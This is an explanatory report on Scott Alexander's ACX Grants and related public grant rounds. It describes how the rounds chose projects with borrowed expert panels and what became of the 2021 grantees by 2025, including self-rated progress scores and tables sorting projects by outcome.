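# What became of the projects funded by Astral Codex Ten Grants and similar public grant rounds

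## Public grant rounds and the problem of judging their results

A public grant round is a round of charitable funding whose organizer publishes the list of recipients, usually with the amount and reason for each grant. In a small round, an individual or small fund typically posts a call for proposals, applicants fill in a short form, and the organizer announces the winners some weeks later. Such rounds generally don't require applicants to have the backing of a university or registered charity, and they involve little paperwork afterwards. The projects funded in a round are its cohort.

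One such program is ACX Grants, run by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX). He has held three rounds since 2021 and published follow-ups on the grantees in 2022 and 2025. He names most grantees publicly, so readers can often find out what became of a project without asking him or the grantee. He identifies a few only by initials and gives almost no detail about some of them, such as two people whose political careers he supported.

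### How ACX Grants began

The first call, posted on Astral Codex Ten in late 2021, offered $250,000 of Alexander's own money, which came from blog subscriptions, gifts from wealthy readers and the sale of a digital token representing one of his posts. Alexander called the program "total 100% plagiarism" of three others, including Fast Grants and EA Funds. The economist Tyler Cowen and the payments entrepreneur Patrick Collison created Fast Grants. EA Funds is a group of grantmaking funds within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good for a given sum.

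Helium Grants, the third model, was much smaller. It began with unconditional grants of $1,000, according to *A list of microgrant programs for your good ideas*. In *Advice on starting a microgrant program*, its founder, Asparouhova, describes reading about 4,000 applications over two years and awarding nearly $40,000 to 26 people. Most of that money came from outside sponsors, about half of whom picked their own grantee. Asparouhova mainly regretted treating the grants as a giveaway at first, and thought a funder should act like an investor and help grantees in ways other than money.

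Alexander also used the investor comparison, to explain why he spread grants among blog readers when effective altruists usually advise donors to give to the most cost-effective charity they can find. He argued that governments and billionaires already fund the large opportunities that are easy to recognize. A person with a moderate amount to give can act as an angel investor, someone who backs very young companies with their own money, and take a chance on projects too small or too odd for a big funder to notice. Some of these projects would reach a limited goal with the first grant alone, while others would produce early results good enough to persuade a larger funder to pay for the rest.

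The call also gave applicants two ways to seek funding elsewhere. Under "ACX Grants +", Alexander forwarded suitable proposals to foundations and rich individuals he knew. Under "ACX Grants ++", he would publish the proposal on the blog so that any reader could fund it. About 500 applicants agreed to the second option, and their proposals totaled about 1,500 pages.

656 people or teams applied. Outside donors, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added $1.3 million. Astral Codex Ten's December 2021 announcement, *ACX Grants Results*, lists 38 grants. They ranged from $1,000 for work on a hazard symbol for hormone-disrupting chemicals to $150,000 for the deworming drug oxfendazole, with a median of $40,000. Others went to a campaign to change how Seattle votes, a plan to breed beetles that digest plastic, and a new prediction market, where users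 bet on future events.

Few of the 38 were about AI, because another funder had offered to take those applications. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, makes grants to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, especially from advanced AI and pandemics. In a 2024 guide to funders, Manifund put its usual spending at $1 million to $5 million a year.

Manifund grew out of the first ACX round. The prediction market on the 2021 list became Manifold Markets, and Manifund is its charitable spinoff. People post projects on Manifund's website, and donors fund them. Manifund has handled payments for ACX Grants since the 2024 round and also runs its own funding programs.

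### The rounds compared

In the ACX rounds, Alexander made the final choice with advice from evaluators, people with relevant knowledge whom he asked to judge applications. Other rounds left the choice to investors or regrantors. An investor buys an impact certificate, a share in the credit for a charitable project, and hopes a retroactive funder will buy it later if the project goes well. A regrantor is an individual who gives out a donor's money at their own discretion. The table's figures for these programs come from Manifund's review of 2023 and its update from early 2024. A dash marks a number that neither these reports nor Alexander's announcements give.

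| Round | Year | Money | Applications | Projects funded | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACX Grants | 2021 | about $1.65 million | 656 | 38 | Alexander, with evaluators |
| ACX Forecasting Mini-Grants | 2023 | $30,000 in prizes | – | 20 won prizes | Investors at the start, Alexander as retroactive funder |
| Manifund regranting | 2023 | about $1.8 million in budgets | no single call | 54, some partly with other donors' money | 16 regrantors |
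| ACX Grants, direct grants | 2024 | about $1.3 million | – | 33 | Alexander, with evaluators |
| ACX Grants, investor-funded part | 2024 | about $50,000 | more than 50 proposals on offer | 12 | Investors |
| Manifund AI safety regranting | 2024 | about $1.6 million in budgets | no single call | – | 6 regrantors |
| ACX Grants | 2025 | about $1.65 million for the 39 listed grants | 654 | 42 | Alexander, with evaluators |

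The Long-Term Future Fund's 2018–2019 grants, the other point of comparison, predate all of these.

The main gap is the number of applications in 2024. The Astral Codex Ten announcement for that year lists 33 winners but not how many people applied, and Manifund's only figure is a forecast of 400 to 800 proposals, made before the round closed. In the other two years, about 6% of applicants received a grant. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19% of its applications between May 2023 and March 2024 and paid out $5.4 million in 141 grants. The difference doesn't mean much, because Alexander passed some of the applicants he turned away to other funders, and others had projects that no available evaluator could assess.

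The money totals are also approximate. For the ACX rounds, they are sums of the published grants, which differ slightly from figures given elsewhere. Alexander later wrote that the first round had raised $1.5 million, and Manifund put the 2024 direct grants at $1.35 million. In 2021, donors were still changing their contributions when the list came out, which may explain part of the gap.

Every ACX round grew larger than planned. Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)* projected $320,000 and perhaps 10 to 15 grants, less than half of what the round ultimately awarded. The 2025 call on Astral Codex Ten projected about $1 million, including $200,000 from Alexander. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the round funded 42 projects, a few of them still secret. Other donors therefore pay for most of the program and have an interest in knowing whether it works.

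### Why "did it work?" is hard to answer

Most of what anyone knows about these projects comes from the people who ran them. For the 2022 follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates*, grantees described their progress and scored it from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning "about as well as expected". No outsider checked these self-reports, and the scores depend on what each grantee had expected. If two teams each planned to test ten water supplies and managed five, the team that had feared it would test none might give itself a 7, while the team that had counted on all ten might give itself a 3. Grantees may also have reason to sound positive, because some apply again. Elaine Perlman, Greg Sadler and Kurtis Lockhart, who work on kidney donation, Australian AI policy and African cities, all won grants in both 2024 and 2025. Nothing suggests that any of the three exaggerated, but readers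 can't rule it out from self-reports alone.

Some grantees do not reply to requests for updates. When Alexander asked for news in 2025, many who had not replied later told him that his request had gone to their spam folders. A grantee may not reply because the project failed, the founder is busy, or the email was lost, and how evaluators count these grantees can change the success rate considerably. If 25 of 40 grantees reply and 20 report success, the success rate is 80% among those who replied. For the whole round, it could be anywhere from 50%, if all the other projects failed, to 88%, if they all succeeded.

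Fields also move at different speeds. A programmer with $20,000 can have a website running in three months. A laboratory with the same sum might spend the first year getting its measurements to work and the next two on animal studies, with any benefit to patients a decade away. A follow-up after one year will therefore make the programmer look more successful, regardless of the merits of the two ideas. Alexander allowed for this in the 2024 call by warning grantees that he might ask for reports after one, three and five years. The oxfendazole project, which received the largest grant of the first round, was still in mid-stage clinical trials after more than three years.

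Even a finished project often produces only an intermediate result, which matters if it leads to something else. For example, a group might win a grant to promote safer battery recycling, and a minister might then announce a review. The group would have done what it promised, but the review would keep lead out of children's blood only if it led to a law that inspectors enforced. Alexander struggled to judge a real case of this kind in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, the 2025 follow-up. Two organizations had used their grant to survey attitudes to human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. The survey appeared in a scientific journal, as planned. He thought well of it but could not tell whether it had made such trials more likely.

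These results also have no common unit. In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay on the first round, Alexander compared two $60,000 proposals. One would use computer simulations to look for new antibiotics, and the other would fund a professor's study of why some countries became more gender-equal than others. He could not put a usable probability on either, and a rough count of the people affected did not settle which mattered more. Finished projects pose the same difficulty, because adding up a new antibiotic target and a good book means deciding what each is worth.

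Counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it, is harder to judge. Suppose a biologist receives $30,000 from a public round and finishes a useful paper. If the biologist's university would have paid the same sum a month later, the grant only sped up the work by a month. Funders seldom learn whether a project would have found other money. Alexander's essay treats this as a practical problem for grantmakers, because a strong proposal has usually gone to several funders at once, and one funder's grant may just free another's money for other projects.

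The grants can also be compared with other uses of the same money. GiveWell, an organization that estimates how much good charities do, calculated at the time that giving about $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, would save one life. At that rate, the $1.5 million of the first round could have saved about 300 people. Alexander accepted this as the standard to beat. A project can therefore achieve everything its application promised and still be a worse use of the money than bed nets.

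Many funders fall back on follow-on funding, the money a project later raises from others, as a sign of success. Outsiders can often verify it, but one funder's decision can influence another's. A charity might win $10,000 from a blogger, mention this to a foundation that is short of time and get $100,000, then show both names to a third donor. The third donor sees two endorsements, though perhaps only the blogger examined the plan. Alexander worried about being that blogger, and wrote that much richer funders might be relying on his judgment, which he himself did not trust.

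Finally, a few large successes can outweigh everything else in a cohort. Suppose a funder makes 40 grants of $25,000, and 39 of them each produce $10,000 worth of good while one produces $5 million. The average is about $135,000 per grant, and the round looks excellent. Without that one project, the average is $10,000, and the round returns less than half of what it spent. A funder can learn almost nothing about which case applies from the share of projects that succeeded, and with only 30 or 40 grants in a round, the difference may come down to luck. The ACX results are somewhat similar. Alexander valued the companies that came out of the first two rounds at very roughly $50 million, much of it from a single company.

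### Five outcome categories

Despite these problems, it is still possible to do a simpler count of what happened to each project. This report uses the five categories below for that count throughout, with examples from Alexander's 2025 follow-up.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered as proposed | The grantee produced the main thing the application promised | The survey on human challenge trials |
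| Changed course and delivered something else | The original plan gave way to a different one, which produced something | A tutoring system whose developer went on to found a company that helps programmers learn unfamiliar code |
| Still in progress | Work continues toward the original aim | Oxfendazole |
| Stopped or failed | The work ended without its main product, or the grantee returned the money | A study of how the brain weighs its own predictions, which proved harder than expected |
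| No public information | There is no update and no public trace clear enough to judge by | A primer on how to achieve political change |

If a grantee sent no update but left public evidence of their work, that evidence determines the category. A team that reports success but asks Alexander to keep the details private counts under "no public information", because outsiders can't tell what it did. The categories describe what a project produced, not how much good it did, so "delivered as proposed" can include a paper that nobody used. "Stopped or failed" includes projects whose grantees returned the money, so those projects cost the donors very little.

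The placements are this reference's own reading of public updates. Alexander does not sort his grantees this way, and some could reasonably go in a different category. For instance, the Seattle campaign set out to introduce approval voting, under which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. It got its measure onto the ballot in 2022. The city council added a rival proposal for ranked ballots, which three council members said they hoped would fail along with the original, and voters narrowly passed the rival. The campaign that the grant paid for took place but its proposal lost, and Seattle is due to use a new voting system in 2027 anyway. In the follow-up, Alexander asked whether that was a success but did not answer.

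## How ACX Grants chose its projects

Before the first round, Alexander had spent years around effective altruism and its conferences on choosing charities, and he thought he knew something about the subject. In a 2022 essay for Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that this helped little once he had 656 applications to read. Besides the antibiotic simulations and the study of gender norms, he had to compare requests for $50,000 for climate measures on state ballots, $30,000 for work on African swine fever in Uganda, and $40,000 to check psychology results by repeating the experiments.

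He first thought of estimating each project's expected value by multiplying the benefit of success by its probability. For the antibiotics project, he found estimates of annual deaths from resistant infections ranging from 30,000 to 1 million, and his guesses at the chance of finding a new drug ranged from 10% down to 0.00001%. The highest combined estimate was more than 30 million times the lowest. He also didn't know whether better laboratories had already tried the same thing, how soon bacteria would become resistant, or whether poor patients could afford the drug. Research might have reduced some of this uncertainty, but people had told him to answer applicants within a month or two, which meant about 11 applications a day even if he took two months.

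### Borrowed experts and a biology panel

Alexander asked people he knew for help. Effective altruist organizations provided specialists in global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future, and other contacts found him people who knew prediction markets and metascience, the study of how research works. No similar group existed for biology, so he assembled a panel of five: a former girlfriend who worked in biotechnology, two of her friends, a regular commenter on his blog, and a woman who had once talked to him about biology at a party.

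The panel was better qualified than this suggests. One of the friends already evaluated biology grants semi-professionally, and the commenter was a graduate student at Harvard. The woman from the party sent detailed notes. In one case, she warned that a little-known type of immune cell would cause a side effect the applicants had not expected. In another, she knew of a laboratory in Kazakhstan that had already studied the problem.

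Alexander then checked how far the five agreed. Their ratings correlated with one another at r = 0.55, while his own uninformed guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores that rise in strict proportion to each other give an r of 1, and unrelated scores give an r of about 0. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one set that the other can account for, about 30% at 0.55 and 2% at 0.15.

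Alexander took the result as a sign that the panel was detecting something real. It does show that the five weren't scoring at random. If 0.55 is the average across the ten possible pairs of evaluators, a standard formula (Spearman–Brown) estimates how well the panel's average score would match that of a second, similar panel:

(5 × 0.55) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.55) ≈ 0.86

A second, similar panel would therefore have ranked the proposals in much the same order. Alexander doesn't report how many proposals the figures cover or exactly how he calculated them, so this is only a rough estimate.

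Agreement among experts is not evidence that they can predict which projects will succeed, because they may all make the same mistake. Biologists who trained at about the same time may share an enthusiasm for a technique that later fails, or a weakness for well-written applications. Three of these five biologists also belonged to one circle of friends. Alexander's 0.15 is therefore evidence that he judged differently from the biologists, but not that he judged worse.

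To test whether the ratings predicted success, someone would have to compare them with what the projects later achieved. That was impossible when Alexander wrote the essay, because the grants had only just gone out, and it is still difficult years later. Proposals with low ratings mostly got no money, so nobody can see what they would have led to if funded, and the funded projects may all have had similar, fairly high ratings. A funder could address this by deliberately funding some low-rated proposals, but few donors would want to pay for that.

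The experts also sometimes disagreed sharply, and on three proposals one evaluator gave the highest possible rating while another gave the lowest. Some of these disputes were about the science. In others, evaluators could agree on what a project would make possible but disagree about whether to fund it. For example, one might support a project because it would let researchers do new things with viruses, while another might oppose it because those new abilities could be used for bioterrorism.

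An average hides this kind of dispute, since a 10 and a 1 have the same average as a 5 and a 6. Alexander does not explain how he settled the three cases. In his 2021 announcement on Astral Codex Ten, he does mention turning down some applications because a reviewer feared that terrorists or dictators, among others, might misuse the work if it succeeded. In those cases, one objection about danger may have outweighed several good scores on scientific merit.

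### The incubator and other things scientists don't check

The biology panel recommended a project that had received money from a startup incubator a few years earlier. Alexander mentioned the project in an online chat with a friend, Misha Gurevich, who invested his own money in startups. Gurevich asked why the team needed a grant, since this incubator was known for funding its companies well. He also noticed that the team's earlier reports listed an impressive executive who was missing from the more recent ones. He thought the most likely explanation was that something had gone wrong, the executive had left, and the incubator had lost confidence.

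The panel had looked carefully at the cells and found the science sound, but nobody on it had asked about the money. Gurevich told Alexander that investors routinely made such checks. Alexander concluded that he had risked $1.5 million on a task that required a skill he hadn't known existed, and he recruited Gurevich as an evaluator. In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, he doesn't confirm that Gurevich was right or report whether the team got a grant.

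Several applicants mentioned that George Church, a famous Harvard geneticist, advised their project. This impressed Alexander until a panel member who had worked for Church explained that Church had many students and found it hard to say no. A biologist from outside Church's lab might have judged the experiments just as well without knowing this.

Experienced grantmakers also considered what an application implied about other funders. They reasoned that a team clever enough to attempt a project must know about the larger foundation that specialized in its field, and was probably applying there too, with Alexander as a backup. If the foundation rejected the team, they argued, he should be wary as well. Alexander wasn't sure they were right, but he turned down some borderline applicants because of this argument.

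### From ratings to grants

Alexander could rule out many applications without an expert's help. A common type had five paragraphs explaining that depression is a serious disease and a sentence or two about the web app that would fight it. A few applicants had no organization and did not intend to start one. They wanted Alexander to start it, or expected it to form once there was money. He judged each application partly by whether it showed that the applicant could carry out the plan, and these did not.

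When he had no expert on a subject, he used rules of thumb. He assumed that a new social network would not displace Facebook, and that nobody would use software for mapping arguments. He thought applicants who asked for a lot of secrecy were less likely to have anything worth stealing. He called these rules prejudices, and said people resort to them when a decision needs ten kinds of expertise at once.

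Scott Alexander also had to decide how much to give each project. He had said that grants would stop somewhere between $50,000 and $100,000, so many people asked for that much, regardless of how much they needed. He thought one project could easily be ten or a hundred times as valuable as another that had asked for the same sum, which was a reason to give a lot to a few projects and nothing to the rest. Mostly he didn't trust his judgment enough to do this. Near the end, though, he dropped the five or six weakest grants on his list, which he admitted he had included mainly to feel that he supported a variety of causes. He gave their money to the oxfendazole project, which most evaluators thought was the most promising, bringing its grant to $150,000, well above the stated limit.

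Scott Alexander admitted that he had funded a few projects because they were fun, appealed to his political views or made him look good. He doubted that they did more good than spending the same money on malaria bed nets would have.

### Finding, raising and judging

The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that anyone thinking of starting a grant round should know what they can do better than existing charities and foundations. Alexander distinguishes three strengths a funder might have: finding proposals, raising money and judging proposals. A person can have one without the others.

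Alexander was most confident about finding proposals. Staff at large foundations had told him that they were shorter of good projects than of money. His best guess was that a foundation sets a minimum standard, such as ten times the benefit of giving cash to very poor people, funds everything that meets it, and saves the rest of its money. If so, a blogger who prompts a few hundred readers to write up their ideas might find a project that a foundation would fund but would never have seen. One reader who had experience judging grants commented on the essay that they didn't believe the foundations, arguing that funders benefit from having many applicants because rejecting most of them makes a program look selective. The reader supposed that 7% of applications might be good. At that rate, Alexander would have had about 46 good proposals in 2021. He made 38 grants, so good projects and money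 would have been about equally scarce.

As for money, some donors trusted Alexander who might not have trusted a foundation. He doubted that many other people could count on this.

An advantage in judging projects was the hardest to claim, because large foundations employ able people to do it full time. Alexander allowed a few exceptions. The organizers of Fast Grants might be as good as the professionals. A donor might also hold values that no foundation shares, or know one field from the inside. For example, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had recently given money only to science and mathematics education. He had studied and taught at one of the programs he funded, and knew people who had attended the others. Alexander thought he might qualify in prediction markets, but noted that most of the few people who knew more about them worked for a large foundation.

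A funder with no such advantage can still follow a simple rule, which Alexander imagined as a rock bearing the words "FUND PRESTIGIOUS PEOPLE WHO OTHER PRESTIGIOUS PEOPLE LIKE". Credentials and endorsements carry some information, and most people who think they can spot what everyone else has missed are wrong. If every funder tried to be original, the obviously good teams would get nothing. But a funder who only follows the rule adds little, because those teams can usually find money elsewhere. To do better, a funder has to look for people the rule would exclude, and accept that most of those grants will fail.

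The rule also becomes less reliable as more funders adopt it, because each new endorsement may rest only on the earlier ones, which economists call an information cascade. Patrick Collison seems to have tried to prevent this. Some applicants told Alexander that Collison had deliberately covered only part of their budget so that they would have to convince other people too. Alexander tried to judge these applications independently, as Collison evidently wanted, but admitted that Collison's name moved them to the top of the pile.

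Some Astral Codex Ten readers thought Alexander had made the job too hard. One warned that a committee of experts borrowed from other organizations would choose much the same projects as those organizations, and that the only thing Alexander could add was his own view. The first concern is fair, since several of his evaluators did come from those organizations. The second is less convincing for biology, where he considered his own view mostly guesswork.

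Another reader suggested that he pick out every proposal he would be happy to fund and then draw lots. If one good project is worth a hundred times another and experts can tell which, a lottery would waste most of the money. If they can't tell, a lottery would choose as well as they do and save weeks of work. The correlation of 0.55 doesn't show whether they can tell, because it only measures agreement. A lottery would have made the experts' ratings easier to test, since projects with quite different ratings would have received money.

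A third reader argued that grants this small go to a person more than a cause, so Alexander should ask applicants for proof of past achievements. Alexander sometimes did choose this way. In 2021 he hesitated over software for estimating land values because counties could ignore it, but he funded it partly because he trusted Lars Doucet, one of the two applicants. In 2025 he and his evaluators had low expectations of software for detecting made-up data, a kind of proposal they saw often. According to Astral Codex Ten, Markus Englund won them over because he had already built the tool, run it on 92 published papers and found irregularities in five.

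### How the panels changed

The 2021 evaluators each read a large share of the applications, for little or no pay. *ACX Grants Results 2024* (Alexander, 2024) describes a small core panel working alongside a few dozen other people, who each looked at one to five proposals. By 2025, evaluators were reading a shortlist and discussing it with the rest of the team. The table shows how many evaluators Alexander credited for each subject in his announcements. Some people asked him not to name them, so the true numbers are higher, and a few people appear under more than one subject.

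| Subject | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Biology | 5 | 4, plus some anonymous | 3 |
| Health and development | 1 | 1 | 5, plus others |
| Animal welfare | 1 | 1 | 1, plus others |
| Forecasting | 1 | – | 2 |
| Science policy and metascience | 1 | – | 1 |
| Politics | 1 | – | – |
| AI | Long-Term Future Fund took the applications | – | 3 |
| Charity and movement building ("meta") | – | – | 2 |
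| Further advisers | A few | A few dozen | 6 outside consultants, plus others |

Three people served in all three rounds: Gurevich, the biology evaluator Ruth Hook and the development evaluator Andrew Martin. At least five of the evaluators and consultants in 2025 had won ACX grants themselves, including Austin Chen of Manifold and Stuart Buck, who had used a 2021 grant to help launch a think tank on science funding. These former grantees know what a small grant can do for a project, but they also belong to the same network as many applicants, which makes the panel more likely to favor people and ideas it already knows.

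Alexander turned down some proposals in all three rounds because nobody available could assess them properly, even when he had more evaluators. The 2025 call on Astral Codex Ten included a sign-up form for experts, who would normally receive one or two proposals in their own field. About 100 of the people who offered to help that year never heard from him, because no proposal clearly matched what they knew. The lack of suitable evaluators is a problem for a program meant to find projects too odd for large funders, because there may be no experts in what those projects propose.

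Alexander sometimes funded projects despite his evaluators' uncertainty. In 2024 he gave $20,000 to a man building drones that hunt mosquitoes by sonar, although Alexander reported that none of the evaluators knew enough about drones to check the calculations fully. Evaluators disagreed about whether ranking fertility clinics was an effective use of charity, but he funded the project, partly because people he trusted had recommended the team very strongly. One grant that year, of $1,000 to campaign against a law used to return runaway minors to their families, was a birthday present for a friend, and other friends helped pay for it.

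According to Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* page, Alexander evaluated every application in the 2024 round and made his direct grants, and the remaining applicants could then offer their projects to investors.

Conflicts of interest became harder to avoid as the network grew. In 2021 Alexander handled them case by case. He told one applicant, whom he had recently dated, that he couldn't judge the application, and he left the decision on Seeds of Science, a journal, mainly to an outside reviewer because its founder had praised his reader surveys in print. In 2025 two of his evaluators won $50,000 each: Gurevich, whose company makes lamps that kill airborne germs, and Nuño Sempere, who runs a team that forecasts disasters. Astral Codex Ten's announcement disclosed both conflicts and the fact that an outside funder was sharing the cost of the two grants. It left out who had judged the applications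 and how much the outside funder paid. That year Alexander also listed conflicts of interest among his reasons for turning down good ideas.

The 2025 round also changed the terms for startups. Some earlier grantees had built valuable companies in which the program had no share, so the new call on Astral Codex Ten proposed replacing some grants with SAFEs ("simple agreements for future equity"), which give the funder a claim to shares later. Other grantees would sign an agreement that took effect only if their project became a company. Any proceeds would go to ACX Grants for future rounds, and applicants with a good reason to refuse could opt out. Alexander promised to keep choosing projects for their charitable value. If he does, the new terms will not affect which projects are selected.

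### The next round

When he announced the 2025 winners, Alexander expected the next round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027. In spring 2026 he gave the date as "provisionally next winter" in *Open Thread 428*, without stating any terms. There was no sign of a call for applications by early December 2026, though he often posts such news in his weekly open threads, where it is easy to miss. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since in 2025 he thought he could afford about five more rounds at the current rate. In the meantime, he agreed to help judge applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a larger grantmaker associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn that has recently concentrated on AI.

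## The 2021 ACX grants after one year and after three

Alexander published follow-ups on the 2021 grants in late 2022 and in June 2025. Both cover 40 projects: the 38 on the original list and two that an anonymous donor funded through ACX Grants +. One grant helped Luca De Leo, who lives in Argentina, get started in AI safety research. The other paid a typist for Saharon Shelah, a prolific Israeli mathematician with many results that existed only in handwriting.

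### Scores and new money in 2022

The first follow-up on Astral Codex Ten includes 33 self-ratings. The other seven projects have no published score, and four of those teams had asked Alexander not to discuss their progress. The 33 scores average 6.7. Alexander reported 6.5 because he included some private projects, which must have scored a little lower. Of the 33, 24 scored themselves above 5, which meant "about as well as expected", and only five below it. If grantees had judged their chances accurately, the average should have been close to 5.

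Alexander offered three explanations. Grantees may have been too pessimistic when they applied, they may have exaggerated their progress a year later, or the projects may really have gone better than expected. It's impossible to tell which was true from the scores alone, but he had some evidence for the third. Just after his grants went out, the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave a great deal of new money to effective altruist causes.

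Several ACX grantees won much larger grants from this fund. Michael Sklar, a statistician writing software to check drug trial designs, soon had two or three people working on it full-time. Allison Berke, who was starting a biosecurity center at Stanford, got money for a summer course for legislative staff. Separately, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $1.6 million to the team developing oxfendazole.

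Alexander thought this might be the most important result of the program, since it moved more money than his own grants had. He hoped his grants had helped by drawing attention to the projects and adding to their credibility. That is plausible, but the FTX fund was already looking for new ways to spend billions of dollars and might have found some of these teams anyway. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, so it could not fund later cohorts.

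Money also came from investors and smaller donors. Five of the 2022 updates give amounts: $2.4 million for Manifold Markets, $1.6 million for oxfendazole, $800,000 for Legal Impact for Chickens, $300,000 for a startup developing drugs that calm the immune system, and $130,000 for Growth Teams, which advises poor countries on economic growth. These total about $5.2 million, more than three times what the round gave to all 38 projects.

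Several grantees told Alexander that the exposure from his blog was as important as the money. This surprised him, because he didn't think he had done much to publicize them. Some had found employees or expert consultants through the announcement. The requests at the end of the follow-up suggest why exposure mattered. Of the 14 grantees who asked for help, half wanted more funding. The others wanted things that a widely read blog could supply more easily, such as a lawyer to hire, laboratory staff, journalists, or sympathetic state legislators.

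### Where the projects stood in June 2025

The table sorts the 40 projects by their status in the second follow-up on Astral Codex Ten. The dollar figures are the amounts Alexander announced in 2021. They leave out the anonymous donor's two grants because Alexander did not give their size.

| Category | Projects | Grant money | Which projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered as proposed | 19 | $605,500 | Seattle voting campaign; search engine for forecasts; job interviews for a future professor; lobbying in Australia; survey on human challenge trials; psychology replications; Crowdfight; research before a PhD on aging; forecasting wiki; Legal Impact for Chickens; tests of drinking water; land valuation; robot for cell cultures; Manifold Markets; Seeds of Science; Good Science Project; Growth Teams; De Leo's start in AI safety; Shelah's typist |
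| Changed course and delivered something else | 3 | $150,000 | Software for drug trials; tutoring system; S's political career |
| Still in progress | 8 | $398,000 | Study of gender norms; safer immune drugs; state climate measures; hazard symbol; oxfendazole; stroke gel; plastic-eating beetles; egg cells from ordinary cells |
| Stopped or failed | 2 | $140,000 | Study of how the brain weighs predictions; RaDVaC |
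| No public information | 8 | $355,000 | Antibiotic targets; mobile slaughterhouses; disaster food models; Stanford biosecurity center; gene editing; psychiatric drug screening; forecasting questions; neutrino thesis |

Alexander marked 13 of the 40 entries as having no update. The land valuation project also lacked one because of a mix-up over his request. More than half of those 13 grantees still left some public trace, and five had done roughly what they promised. De Leo was running the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. The Good Science Project had become a working think tank, and Alexander believed its proposals for reforming the National Institutes of Health had influenced Congress. David Bahry had finished his research on rockfish and seemed to have started a PhD. The forecasting wiki and the journal Seeds of Science had both been set up as planned, though neither flourished.

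Of the other eight, only Tatiana Segura's laboratory at Duke University was clearly still at work, and it continued to publish on a gel meant to help the brain heal after a stroke. RaDVaC, a group that designs open-source vaccines, had apparently become inactive.

That leaves six silent projects that outsiders can't judge. Some had looked promising. Pedro Silva had finished most of his antibiotic simulations by 2022, and the psychiatric drug team told Alexander in 2024 that it had made something exciting and would start a company, though he couldn't find the company. Failure didn't always lead to silence, since Nils Kraus replied to Alexander even though his project had plainly failed. Outsiders also can't judge the Stanford and gene-editing projects, because those teams kept their results private. The share of the cohort that delivered as proposed therefore ranges from just under half, if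 all eight of these projects failed, to about two-thirds, if all eight delivered.

### The borderline cases

Some of the other placements depend on what one thinks the grant was for. Sklar's team wrote the open-source software and the paper it had planned, and made its method about 10 million times more efficient. It showed the work to American and European drug regulators, who encouraged the team to start by using it as an extra analysis in applications. Then GPT-4 came out, and the team switched to AI safety. If the grant was for the software, the project could count as delivered.

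Alice Evans's grant was for fieldwork on gender equality and a book. She did fieldwork in more than a dozen countries, but there was no news of the book in 2025. Lucas Kirschman's group raised mealworms on plastic for three generations and isolated 20 kinds of bacteria that could oxidize it. The group posted a preprint, but reviewers at the journal *PLoS ONE* wanted further tests, such as measuring how much mass the plastic lost.

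Two of the projects in progress have departed from their original plans. Trevor Klee wanted his startup to make safer immune drugs for people, but he found human trials too expensive and began developing a treatment for cats with kidney disease. He hopes to use the proceeds to return to drugs for people. Yoram Bauman set out to get climate measures passed or onto the ballot in seven states by 2024. He missed that goal after a Nebraska bill died in committee and a Utah campaign collected too few signatures. His project counts as in progress because he is preparing another Utah campaign for 2028. He has also written a romantic comedy about a carbon tax campaign, without using grant money, and it sold out six performances at a festival in Salt Lake City.

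A strict count would move six projects out of the first row, leaving 13 delivered as proposed. Seattle's measure lost, the wiki is mostly inactive, and Seeds of Science has closed. Manifold and the land-valuation team both changed their plans as they grew. Crowdfight, which matches scientists with others who can help them, gave no figures on how many people had used it. A generous count would instead bring the row to 24 by adding the drug-trial software, Evans's fieldwork, the beetle study, RaDVaC's published vaccine designs and the Stanford center, which had hired three research assistants by 2022.

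Many projects in the first row were modest. The drinking-water team wrote instructions for testing household pipes and tried them in two homes, where it found no meaningful levels of the germs it was looking for. Shelah's typist helped make more than 50 papers and preprints available. The psychology team tried to replicate 11 papers and confirmed nine. Alexander had funded the replication project and tried to follow its founder's work, but he admitted he had missed that it had been running for years.

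### Did the 2022 scores predict anything?

The self-ratings can be compared with what happened by 2025.

| Score in 2022 | Projects | Delivered | Changed course | In progress | Stopped | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 13 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1–5 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| None published | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

High self-ratings did not predict delivery. Grantees who gave themselves 8 or more delivered about as often as those who gave themselves 6 or 7. The lowest-rated group delivered somewhat less often, but it had only nine projects, and the gap would have disappeared if two had turned out differently. Grantees who delivered had rated themselves 6.8 on average, and the rest 6.6.

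Three teams gave themselves a 10 in 2022: those working on the drug-trial software, oxfendazole and the Stanford center. By 2025, Sklar's software team had left its field, oxfendazole was still in trials, and the Stanford group was keeping its results private. All three had just received large grants from the FTX Future Fund or Open Philanthropy when they rated themselves, so their scores may partly reflect relief at having money for the next few years.

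Of the two projects that scored 9, Manifold became one of the cohort's best-known successes. The other, Ivy Natal, was a startup trying to turn ordinary human cells into eggs or sperm. By 2025 it had switched on many of the right genes but had not completed the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Judging by its website, it seemed to be turning to cattle breeding. Alexander couldn't easily check its scientific claims, because the only evaluator he trusted to understand them had founded a competitor.

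Kraus gave his project a 1 because his PhD had taken too long and he had not started. His low score was a good predictor of the outcome, but Growth Teams, one of the most successful projects, had given itself only a 6.

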